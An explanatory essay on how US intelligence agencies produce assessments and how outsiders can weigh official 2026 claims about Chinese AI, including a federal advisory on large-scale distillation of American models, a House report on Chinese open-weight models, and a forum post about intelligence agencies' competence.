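# Reading intelligence assessments of foreign AI programs from outside government

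## How intelligence agencies turn collected information into an assessment

An intelligence assessment is a written judgment by government analysts about a foreign country, group or technology. The analysts draw on human sources, intercepted communications, imagery, technical sensors and public material, and fill gaps with assumptions. Governments use assessments when they set export controls, buy weapons or go to war, and they keep most of them secret. This secrecy is a problem for debates about artificial intelligence, because people who argue that the United States must race China, or that it could safely slow down, often appeal to what American agencies supposedly know, usually without having read the assessments.

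### The agencies that matter for foreign technology

The US intelligence community consists of 18 agencies and departmental offices that collect and analyse intelligence for the federal government. Only some of them can contribute much on a subject like chips. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and employs analysts who write on nearly everything. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and other electronic signals. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) interprets satellite and aerial images, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign armed forces and their weapons.

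Two small offices carry more weight than their size suggests. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research runs no spies, but its analysts read everyone else's reporting and have a reputation for disagreeing with it. The Energy Department's intelligence office can put a question to the physicists and computer engineers at the national laboratories. (The Commerce Department, which administers export controls on chips, is not a member of the community at all. It is a customer.)

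The Director of National Intelligence sits above them, at least on paper. Congress created the post in 2004, and *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) traces it to the failures over the September 2001 attacks and over the weapons in Iraq that the agencies had described but nobody found. The Director runs no operations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the community's budget, ranks subjects for collection, manages the president's daily intelligence briefing and houses the National Intelligence Council.

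The National Intelligence Council is supposed to bring the agencies' views together. *Estimating the estimators* (Griffin) describes how its senior experts, the national intelligence officers, condense those views into National Intelligence Estimates. *An invisible agency produces security intelligence* (Treverton and Hutchings, 2019) dates the Council to 1979 and its forerunner, the Board of National Estimates, to the Truman years. Most of the Council's staff are on loan from the CIA and other agencies, which has recently caused it considerable trouble.

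The intelligence community makes no policy recommendations, according to ODNI. An assessment might cover how many chips a rival can make and what follows if it makes them, but never whether to tighten export controls. Sherman Kent, the early CIA analyst who shaped the estimating tradition, wanted analysts to stand behind the policymakers "with the book opened at the right page".

### One question, from request to answer

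Suppose an official who works on export controls asks how many AI chips country X can make next year. (The country, figures and dispute in this example are invented.) Textbooks call the process of answering her question the intelligence cycle. Real offices mix up the order of the steps, and collectors often hold relevant material before anyone asks for it, but the textbook order shows well enough where content is added to an answer and where it is lost.

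Someone first has to turn the question into a requirement, meaning an instruction that a collector can act on. A staff officer decides what counts as an AI chip, and whether "can make" means the most the factories could produce or the number they are going to produce. The officer may not tell the official about these decisions, and the requirement may be narrower than the question she asked. It also has to compete with requirements on other subjects, such as missiles and coups, for the same linguists and satellite passes. The Director's office ranks these subjects in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. If chips rank low, the analyst works mostly from what is already on file.

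The agencies then collect several kinds of information. Satellite pictures show the factory's floor area and its power lines. An intercepted message might contain an order for spare parts. An engineer at the plant may know what share of the finished chips pass testing, which satellite pictures cannot show. Trade journals, customs figures and laboratory dissection of a chip bought on the open market provide much more information without any spying. Together, these sources provide detail that the official could not get elsewhere, but the coverage is uneven because agencies collect what they can reach, which is not necessarily what the question requires. The engineer may also know only the figure that the plant's managers report to their ministry, which may be false because managers in any country sometimes lie to their superiors.

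Most of this material is useless until translators and imagery specialists process it. A reports officer at the collecting agency then writes up the useful part as a raw report, a few paragraphs passing on what one source provided. The officer replaces the source's name with a vague description of the source's access and reliability. Suppose the engineer said that four chips in ten work, on a good week. If the translator or the reports officer drops "on a good week," later readers won't know that the figure applies only to good weeks. Because the description of the source is vague, an analyst may also count two reports from the same engineer as two sources.

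No one tries to answer the question until this stage. The CIA's analyst estimates from imagery and purchase records that country X will put 8,000 silicon wafers a month into AI chips, or 96,000 a year. Each wafer has room for about 60 chips of this size, which makes 5.76 million potential chips. If four in ten work, country X gets 2.3 million chips. If three in ten work, it gets 1.7 million, and if half work, 2.9 million. The estimate therefore varies by more than a million chips depending on the share that work, and the analyst's figure for that share comes from one remark made eight months ago.

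Each chip also needs five stacks of a special fast memory that country X can barely make for itself. Its stockpile of 8 million stacks is enough for 1.6 million chips, however well the factory runs. The analyst assumes that smugglers will cover the shortfall and estimates 2.3 million chips. This gives the official the number he or she wanted, but it rests on an assumption that no source reported.

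Colleagues and managers review the draft. If it will be issued in the name of the whole intelligence community, analysts from other agencies review it too, often line by line. This catches errors, since someone at the NSA may have seen a cancelled order that the CIA's analyst missed. It also softens the wording. Suppose the Energy Department's engineers accept a figure of 2.3 million chips, while the State Department's bureau expects the smuggling to stop and puts the ceiling at 1.6 million. The drafters can look for a sentence everyone will accept, such as "country X will likely make at least 1.5 million AI chips". That sentence tells the official nothing about memory, which is the one thing her export controls could affect. Or the drafters can print 2.3 million and record the State Department's dissent beside it. The dissent is much more useful to her because it shows that the higher figure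 depends on the smuggling continuing.

Britain handles disagreement differently from the United States. Its Joint Intelligence Committee, which dates from 1936 and sits in the Cabinet Office, brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from policy departments such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. A central staff drafts the assessment, and the committee agrees on a single text, normally with no dissenting footnotes. Policy officials therefore help make the judgment itself, which they do not do in an American estimate. An outsider cannot infer from the absence of dissent in a British paper that no one on the committee disagreed.

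Delivery is the last step, and much can still be lost there. A briefer may have only a few minutes with a minister or a president, who will remember the number but forget the memory stacks. The reader may also disagree with the assessment. Griffin quotes Paul Wolfowitz, who was later a senior Pentagon official during the Iraq War, complaining in 1995 that he often felt as able to form an informed opinion as the agencies' people.

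### The main products

The same finding looks very different from one document to another. The example is invented, including the wording in the last column.

| Product | Who writes it | Who reads it | How the chip answer might appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw report | A reports officer at the agency that collected the information | Analysts, and some senior officials | An engineer with direct access remarked in the spring that four chips in ten work |
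| President's Daily Brief | Mostly CIA analysts, under the Director's management | The president and a small circle of officials | Country X will probably make more than two million AI chips next year |
| National Intelligence Estimate | A national intelligence officer, with all the agencies concerned | Senior officials and members of Congress with access | Production will probably reach about 2.3 million; the State Department's bureau expects no more than 1.6 million, because memory is short |
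| Annual Threat Assessment | The Director's office, with the agencies | Congress and the public | Country X is expanding its production of advanced chips to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers |

Leaks and speeches constantly mix up raw reports, which are evidence, with estimates, which are conclusions. "Intelligence shows that four in ten work" could mean that the whole intelligence community has weighed the evidence, or that one engineer once mentioned the figure. The President's Daily Brief has the most important reader but very little room for caveats. An estimate has room for them but can take months, which is a long time in AI. The Annual Threat Assessment, the community's unclassified report to Congress, is the only one of these four kinds of document that an outsider can count on seeing, but it no longer includes the figure.

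### Classification, and why the source matters more than the fact

American officials classify a document by the harm that its release could do. They mark it Confidential if they would expect damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Agencies also divide some material into compartments. Material from intercepts or sensitive human sources usually goes only to people admitted to its compartment, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. Further markings control how a document may be shared. One bars release to any foreigner, and another permits release to named countries, often the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing arrangement of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

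The level reflects the harm that disclosure would do, including to the source, rather than the importance or reliability of the information. A dull fact can therefore be Top Secret because of where it came from, and an alarming fact from a trade journal may need no protection. In the engineer's case, it may be common gossip in the industry that four chips in ten work at a certain plant, and publishing that would harm nobody. But if an American report gives the figure for a particular production line in a particular week, and only six people knew it, country X's security service has six suspects. If it identifies the engineer, he may be imprisoned or killed, and the agency loses everything he would have reported over the next ten years. Intercepts are just as easily lost, because people who learn that their telephone call has been quoted will change how they talk.

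Agencies can share a fact without revealing its origin by using a tearline. The author writes a second version of the report with the revealing details removed, which can go to readers with lower clearances or to foreign partners. Those readers get the claim but have to take its quality largely on trust. People outside government have to do the same with much of what officials later say in public.

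The rules for this process are far more open to the public than the assessments it produces. The Federation of American Scientists' list *Intelligence Community Directives* includes public directives on collection priorities, sourcing, the National Intelligence Council, tearlines and control markings.

### The standards that analysts are supposed to meet

One of those directives matters more than the rest to anyone reading assessments. Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, sets the standards for analysis across all the agencies. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has five. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must follow nine standards of tradecraft, which in plain words are these:

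1. Describe where the information came from and how far to trust it, including the chance that someone planted it.
2. State how uncertain the main judgments are, and why. (Here the directive contains a fixed scale of probability words, along with a rule for keeping them apart from statements of confidence.)
3. Keep reported information, assumptions and judgments separate, and explain what happens to a judgment if its assumption fails.
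4. Weigh other explanations and outcomes, especially where an unlikely one would have large effects.
5. Write about what the reader needs to know, implications included.
6. Put the main message first and argue for it clearly, without hiding contrary evidence.
7. Tell the reader whether the judgment has changed since last time, and point out serious disagreement between agencies.
8. Be as accurate as the information allows, and don't duck a hard call for fear of being wrong.
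9. Use charts, maps or pictures where they work better than words.

If the CIA's analyst had followed the third of these, the official would have read that the figure of 2.3 million chips depends on smuggled memory and falls to 1.6 million without it. She would also have learned of the State Department's disagreement if the analyst had followed the seventh.

Whether analysts do follow them is harder to know from outside. Each agency has to review its own products against the standards, and ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished pieces and surveys the analysts. An ombuds hears complaints about bias or political pressure. Treverton, who once chaired the Council, recalls receiving regular assessments both of the quality of its work and of whether it risked becoming politicised. Curlee and Feinberg are cooler. They credit the directive with a modest improvement, mainly that readers can now compare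 one agency's product with another's, and they point out that its ideas differ little from what Kent published in 1949. They also doubt the ombuds, who in their view answers to the same leadership that would apply the pressure. On paper the post is independent, but it does report to one of the Director's deputies. (Curlee spent 20 years as a CIA analyst and is a sharp critic of the recent changes at ODNI, which is worth bearing in mind when reading the pair on this subject.)

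ICD 203 was first issued in 2007 and replaced in 2015, and it has changed little since. Technical amendments have made yearly training compulsory and strengthened the ombuds's position, but the five analytic standards and nine tradecraft standards remain. According to the intelligence community's page on the *IC Analytic Standards*, the Director approved the standards again in June 2023. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes ICD 203 under a notice that all such policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction". No replacement had appeared publicly by early December 2026.

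### The Director's office and the Council at the end of 2026

The people who apply the directive have faced much more disruption than the directive itself. In August 2025 the then Director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0. It dissolved three centres, which covered foreign influence, cyber threats, and weapons proliferation and biosecurity, and moved their functions into the Council and the directorate above it, according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. On paper, this gave the Council more work.

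Gabbard dismissed the Council's chair and vice chair in 2025, after an assessment that undercut the president's case for certain deportations. By late June 2026, about 20 more staff had gone, including senior officers who oversaw analysis on Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). Will Ruger, the deputy director who effectively led the Council, was on administrative leave by then (Curlee and Feinberg write that Pulte fired him). ICD 203 also makes his post responsible for enforcing the analytic standards.

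ODNI as a whole had about 2,000 employees in January 2025 and little more than half that by July 2026, according to congressional aides in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). The exact size is secret, and the announced percentages don't give a firm figure. Some of the expertise stayed in government, because many of the officers Pulte claimed to have fired went back to their home agencies, as officials told Lillis, Holmes and colleagues in *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*. Those officials also accepted that parts of the office had grown too big. But one of them called the Council "severely understaffed", and a posting there had become one for career officers to avoid.

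Jay Clayton, who became Director in August 2026, has tried to reverse some of this. He wants the office to return to its traditional role of coordinating the agencies, according to Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times. Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that by November he was asking some of the departed staff to return. But the CIA has been reluctant to lend the Council analysts, according to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026). The Council relies on borrowed analysts and can do little without the CIA, which lends it the most.

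On the question about chips, the agencies can still collect information and the CIA can still produce its estimate of 2.3 million. The weak point is the review, where the State Department's bureau would have objected and someone would have had to record the objection. An American judgment on foreign AI from the second half of 2026 is more likely than one from 2024 to be a single agency's view, though outsiders can't tell how much more likely.

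Clayton also took charge of the White House's AI portfolio in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In November, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that he would act as national cyber director too. The official whose office coordinates judgments about foreign AI programs now also helps make American AI policy, which fits awkwardly with the intelligence community's practice of making no policy recommendations.

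## Finding out who is speaking and what question they were asked

When Clayton talks about Chinese AI, he may be speaking as head of the intelligence community, as the White House's lead on AI or as its chief of cyber policy. A newspaper will probably print his statement the same way each time. But when he speaks as head of the intelligence community, analysts from several agencies may have reviewed the statement. In the other two roles, he may be arguing for a policy based on what his own staff told him.

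Most official claims about foreign AI have a milder form of this problem. Before weighing any evidence, a reader can learn a lot by finding out who stands behind a claim, who reviewed it and what its author hoped to get from it.

| Kind of statement | Who stands behind it | What review it passed | What its author may want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated assessment | The intelligence community, with any dissents recorded | Analysts from several agencies argue over the text under ICD 203 | To avoid being wrong and to protect sources, which can make the wording bland |
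| Advisory from one agency or a few | Only the agencies named on the cover | Those agencies' own reviewers; the others need not agree | To get companies to act, and to be seen helping |
| Congressional report | The members who sign it, sometimes from one party | Committee staff; agencies may check it for secrets but do not approve its conclusions | To pass a bill or build support for a policy |
| Official's testimony, speech or memo | The official, and usually the department | Colleagues clear a prepared text; nobody clears answers to questions | A budget, a policy or the president's approval |
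| Anonymous official | Nobody in public; the reporter vouches for the source | The news outlet's editors | Unknown, but often to promote a policy or sink one |
| Leak | The document's original author, if it is genuine | Whatever the document passed before; nobody reviews the leaker's choice of pages | The leaker's purpose, which may differ from the author's |
| Technical evaluation | The people who ran the tests | Outsiders can repeat the tests if the method and the model are public | Depends on the tester, who may have a rival product or a policy to defend |

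The last column shows where to expect exaggeration, but it is no reason to disbelieve anyone, since the people with an interest in a claim often know the most about it.

Press coverage can make it hard to tell which row a claim belongs in. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. PC Gamer described his memo as seen by the Financial Times, which makes it sound like a leak. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, the White House published it, so it was a named official's statement from an office that makes policy. Kratsios wrote that the government "has information indicating" these campaigns, which is weaker than a judgment that they took place, because a single credible raw report would justify the phrase.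 Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) pointed out that the memo appeared a month before Trump was due in Beijing to press for economic concessions.

"Testimony to Congress" can also refer to many kinds of claims. Yusuf Mahmood, an outside witness, told the House Select Committee on China that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of stealing American capabilities. OpenAI had made the accusation in a memo to the same committee two months earlier. The claim came from a company and reached the hearing without passing through an intelligence agency, yet a writer could accurately say that Congress had heard evidence of Chinese theft.

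### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

Kratsios, OpenAI and Mahmood were all talking about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. It is an ordinary technique. Toner (2026) told the Senate that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and that academics routinely distil commercial models for research. American companies object when a competitor does it in bulk, against their terms of use and through disguised accounts.

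On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI took up the complaint in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024. The detail is unusual for a public document. For example, Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi-K2 model on data from GPT-4o and Kimi-K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. The agencies also describe the companies' methods, such as buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sending requests through a grey market of resellers known as transfer stations.

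A paper can have three agencies' names on its cover without being a coordinated intelligence assessment. One of the three here, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defends civilian networks and isn't part of the intelligence community. The CIA and the intelligence offices of the State and Energy Departments have most of the people who could judge how a foreign lab builds its models, but their names are not on it. Readers outside government can't tell whether those agencies agree with the paper.

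The question the three agencies were answering matters as much as their names. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, Trump gave officials, including the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA, 120 days to form partnerships that would help American companies protect their AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks". The advisory came out 95 days later and refers to that memorandum and to a second one on distillation alone, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). So the agencies were probably answering the question of what Chinese companies are doing to American models and how American companies can stop it. An analyst explaining why DeepSeek's models are good would have had to weigh distillation against the company's engineers,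 its chips and its own research, which a warning for security teams doesn't require.

The claims in the advisory therefore deserve different amounts of trust. The best supported are about accounts and traffic, because American companies can see these in their own records. Seven months earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which the company attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. At roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange, that is 16 billion tokens, so the agencies' public total of billions of tokens over millions of exchanges may add nothing to what one company had already announced. The agencies do name three more Chinese companies and three more American victims. According to SecureWorld, they also point to the industry's own disclosures about proxy networks,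 so some of their evidence may be Anthropic's.

Traffic through a transfer station doesn't prove distillation, either. According to Lawfare, the customers include students, professors, software developers and hobbyists, who use these services because American companies don't sell to China. Telling a laboratory from a crowd of students therefore depends on the volume and pattern of the questions. The agencies describe both in general terms, according to SecureWorld: thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, and groups of accounts that have similar registration and payment details and switch often between models. A million questions on one topic would be hard to attribute to students, but a few thousand might come from a busy reseller.

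It is harder to find out what happened to the outputs than who requested them. Anthropic can see the questions and its answers, but it can't see whether Moonshot put those answers into the training data for Kimi-K3. The agencies could have learned that from a source in China, or inferred it from the type of question, the timing and the finished model's behaviour. They do not say which, and a source inside the company would be much better evidence than an inference from timing.

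The dates are also a problem. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on a dozen American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, and their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies themselves write that R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek kept updating both models, so perhaps the drafters meant later versions and only the time window is wrong. But a reviewer who followed the field closely would have caught the error. It doesn't disprove the campaigns, but it makes the rest of the list less trustworthy, because an outsider can't check most of it this way.

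The boldest claim is that distillation forms the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale alone can't establish it, because a large amount of copying may still be a small part of a larger effort. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 16 billion is about 0.1% of that. The agencies could still be right, because distilled data usually goes into the last stages of training, where a small amount of good material can change a model a great deal. To show that distillation is the core, someone would have to estimate how good the models would be without it.

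The statement in the summary closest to a conventional intelligence judgment, and the only one with a probability word, is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a modest charge, since American officials also know about much that American companies do without having ordered it. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* warned readers not to treat the phrase as a stronger claim. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* nonetheless includes stronger claims, that the government tacitly encouraged the companies and that their development strategy was part of China's industrial policy.

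Some passages are advocacy. The agencies call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million "misleading" because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. They cite DeepSeek's own technical report for the figure and offer no estimate of their own. DeepSeek had already written that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research. The agencies also urge American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, a recommendation that a National Intelligence Estimate would not contain. According to The Next Web, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the document an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to the publication's questions.

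### The November 2026 House report

The chairmen of two House committees used the advisory ten weeks later. Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, both Republicans, published *Beijing's AI Playbook* on November 20, about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Select Committee's 2025 report on DeepSeek had also carried the name of its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, as South Asian Herald's *Congressional Report Flags China's DeepSeek AI as Major U.S. National Security Threat* recorded. Signatures from both parties mean that someone with different interests had a chance to object to the wording, which is a political check rather than an analytic one.

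In the foreword on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, the chairmen list their sources: documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor), classified briefings, talks with American AI developers and security executives, closed roundtables, and the September advisory. Because these sources are so mixed, a reader needs to sort the findings by source.

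The claims about adoption are the strongest, because the companies supplied the facts about themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the main ones. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure, and its assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, meaning at least $5,000 in computing costs. Replacing one of them could take six months, though DoorDash could move most other uses almost at once. Anysphere built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's. The chairmen also report that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository over the past year. None of this required an intelligence agency, and the companies could contradict it if it were false.

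The chairmen rely heavily on the September advisory for the finding that Chinese progress rests on American models, so that finding has the same weaknesses as the advisory. To show that Beijing spreads open-weight models deliberately, they cite Chinese public documents, including a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". These documents are decent evidence of what the government wants, but weaker evidence that it controls what a company releases. The finding on growing risks draws partly on technical tests of Chinese models, which others can repeat.

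One sentence in the foreword goes well beyond the advisory: "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap." In September, the agencies wrote that companies took the outputs and that the government likely knew. Two months later, the chairmen named the government itself as the user, citing the same advisory as their public evidence. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quoted the sentence, and its readers would have no reason to suspect that the agencies had said only that the government likely knew.

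Two reports from the House Select Committee on China each emphasise the evidence that supports their recommendations. In April 2026 the committee stressed China's "lagging model capabilities" and blamed them on weak chips, while arguing that American control of chipmaking equipment still worked and that Washington should use it more forcefully. In November, Moolenaar and Garbarino wrote that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month Chinese lag in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. They were arguing for an American open-weight program and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems. Both statements can be true, since stronger Chinese models came out in between and the November one concerns particular areas.

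Members of Congress are supposed to advocate, and the chairmen do so openly. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) makes 12 recommendations, and the chairmen titled its press release with the claim that China is trying to get American companies "addicted". It would be a mistake to cite the report as the agencies' findings.

The classified annex makes that mistake tempting because its listing, the last in the contents, suggests that anyone with a clearance can read the secret proof. An outsider can infer from its existence that the chairmen had classified material to attach, but very little else. The annex might support the sentence about Beijing, expand on the public annex about Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) and the Chinese army's cyber force, or contain doubts that the foreword leaves out. A committee decides what goes into its own annex, so even accurate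 intelligence reports there would not amount to the agencies' judgment on the chairmen's conclusions.

By the end of November 2026, someone could cite Anthropic, OpenAI, Kratsios, three federal agencies and two congressional committees as sources for the claim of large-scale Chinese distillation. At least two of these sources are independent, because Anthropic and OpenAI each had their own records. It is hard to tell how many of the others are, because the later authors drew on the earlier ones and on private talks with the same companies, which compete with the Chinese developers they accuse. The core charge of mass copying through disguised accounts is still very probably true, but its repetition in official documents adds much less to that probability than the number of documents suggests.

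### "Who is ahead?" may have no intelligence answer

Intelligence agencies seldom measure the gap between China and America that the chairmen describe, because they study foreigners. Judging who is ahead also requires knowing how good the best American models are, including unreleased ones, and how much computing power the American labs will have for the next ones. A CIA analyst who follows DeepSeek has no special access to information about OpenAI, and American law tightly limits what the CIA and NSA may collect on American companies.

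Defence planners call a comparison of one's own side with a rival a net assessment. From 1973 the Pentagon had a small office for this, which studied military competition in general. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's closure in March 2025 and asked for a plan to rebuild it in another form. A net assessment of AI would have to combine foreign intelligence with the American labs' most valuable trade secrets, and the labs would have reasons not to take part.

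The published record fits this division of labour. The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, as quoted by The Cipher Brief, describes China as the most capable competitor in AI. This description ranks China among America's competitors but doesn't give the distance between Chinese and American labs. The Cipher Brief takes figures for that distance from other sources, reporting some estimates of three to six months for Chinese open models and one of about seven months from Epoch AI, a research group. These estimates compare public models. Carlos Perez, a security executive quoted in the same article, says that China also has models that are not public, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.

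Officials do say which country is ahead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that China was willing to discuss AI because "we are in the lead". He may well have been right, but he was explaining a negotiation and did not attribute the comparison to any agency.

A researcher will learn more by asking narrower questions about the foreign side. How many advanced chips can Chinese factories make next year? Has Moonshot trained a stronger model than the one it released? Will Beijing restrict foreign access to its best models? An intelligence collector can try to answer each of these, though the attempt may fail. Information about the American side then has to come from the labs, government testers or public data, and whoever combines the two is responsible for the resulting comparison.

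Officials also shape what intelligence agencies collect by the questions they ask. If policymakers keep asking how China steals American technology, the agencies will build up a thick file on theft and a thin one on Chinese research. Someone who later reads both files may conclude that China mostly steals, even if everything in them is true.

### How AI ranks among collection priorities

The president and the members of the National Security Council begin the ranking in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework by saying what they most need to know. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence turns their answers into a list of subjects paired with countries or groups, so Chinese AI could rank high while another country's AI ranks low. Agencies use the ranking when they assign linguists, satellite time and case officers. The government publishes the procedure but not the ranks.

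The public instructions do show AI becoming a higher priority. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that agencies monitor foreign frontier AI projects (those at or near the highest capability of the time) that might affect national security. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* lists the Energy Department, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Council among the bodies involved in assessing these projects. Such a plan states intentions, which agencies can neglect when money is short.

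Trump's memorandum of June 2026 is firmer. It tells the Director to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", from chips and data centres through models to applications, and to cover foreign AI governance as well. This is the best public evidence that AI is now a high priority. But the White House set no deadline for this task, though it gave many of the memorandum's other tasks 90 or 120 days, and it named no report that the Director must produce. The task covers only foreign AI, so it does not call for a comparison with American labs. It also concerns technologies and policies that "pose a threat", which a busy manager could read narrowly. A narrow reading might exclude whether Chinese regulators would enforce a safety agreement, a question of great interest to AI governance researchers.

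Congress's public instructions have been more about protecting American systems and companies than about learning what Chinese labs are doing. It barred the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to The Cipher Brief, but that rule doesn't require anyone to learn about the company. In 2025 members also proposed a bill that would have the NSA plan how to help secure American AI companies, according to IAPS, an AI policy think tank. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, former officials testified that the agencies had not kept up with Chinese efforts to steal technology, as Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported. They wanted more resources for protection, which is reasonable, but an officer catching spies at American labs is not finding out what Chinese labs are doing. Congress also gives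 the agencies instructions in classified annexes to its intelligence bills, so a lack of public orders to collect on Chinese AI is weak evidence that no such orders exist.

Even a top rank only leads to more effort. Recruiting someone with access to a research group can take years, and the person may leave the company the following month. An order from June 2026 would probably have produced some new analysis of existing material by December, but little new secret information.

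### Treating the agencies as all-knowing, or as useless

Intelligence agencies may have little evidence about a foreign AI program for the ordinary reasons described above: nobody asked about it, the subject ranked low, or the collector had no access. They may also know about a program and not have told the public. People who have never seen an assessment often assume instead that the agencies know nearly everything. They reason that if China had a secret project to build a vastly superior AI, the CIA would have found it, so silence means that there is no project. When an official hints at danger, they assume that the agencies have extensive proof.

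The shock over DeepSeek in January 2025 encouraged the opposite view, that bureaucrats can't follow a fast technical field and researchers can safely ignore them. But the shock among policymakers doesn't show that analysts were surprised too. Oliver Guest, one of the researchers IAPS quotes, wrote that many policymakers seemed completely caught off guard, although some open sources had pointed to the company months before. An analyst may have missed DeepSeek, or may have written a paper about it that no one read. The public evidence doesn't settle which, and the two problems have completely different remedies.

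*EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against dismissing these agencies. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people concerned with AI risk belong to it. The post's author divides an agency into soft parts, which are corrupt or idle, and hardened parts, which are competent and keep their secrets. On this account, staff leave the soft parts more often, so most former employees whom outsiders meet come from there, and outsiders assume the whole agency is similar. The author adds that people wrongly judge top officials by middling ones, and that agencies benefit from looking harmless. Anyone who underestimates the agencies for these reasons would leave out a major actor when forecasting how governments will react to powerful AI.

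Turnover could strongly skew an outsider's view of an agency. If a hypothetical agency has 500 people in weak offices and 500 in strong ones, and a fifth of the first group and a twentieth of the second leave each year, then 100 people leave the weak offices and 25 leave the strong ones. Four in five leavers come from weak offices, so someone who judged the agency by its leavers would think far too little of it.

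But the author asserts the difference in turnover without measuring it, and in AI the opposite could be true. An analyst who understands how labs train models can earn several times a government salary at one of them, so the strong offices may lose people fastest. More importantly, knowing that a sample is biased doesn't tell anyone what is in the unseen part. Secrecy hides failures as well as successes. If outsiders can't see the top of an agency, they should be less sure that it is incompetent, but they can't conclude anything more. The idea that agencies disguise themselves as bumbling makes things worse, because every sign of incompetence can then count as evidence of skill. The author sees this danger and concedes that, apart from policy results and publicly known operations, there is "little good data" either way.

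The post's checkable claims do not hold up very well. Its author calls it "unambiguously a mistake" to dismiss lie detection as inaccurate, but a commenter replied that the cited paper does not appear to support this. The author also writes that intelligence employees virtually never take bribes from foreign agencies. This may be right about rates, but Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling the Soviet Union the names of the agency's sources there in 1985. He received more than two million dollars, and the CIA took nine years to catch him. The author bases the claim that EA as a whole underestimates the agencies on their own conversations, though one commenter's reply fits it: that the agencies leave the movement alone because they are "not very efficient".

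A deeper problem with using the post to read assessments is that its main concern is power. An agency that can infiltrate an organisation or wreck someone's career is dangerous whether or not it understands machine learning. A reader of assessments needs to know how well the agency understands a particular foreign lab, and its skill at infiltration or wrecking careers is little evidence of that. The post's most useful idea for this reader is that competence is uneven, applied to offices and subjects instead of to a hidden elite.

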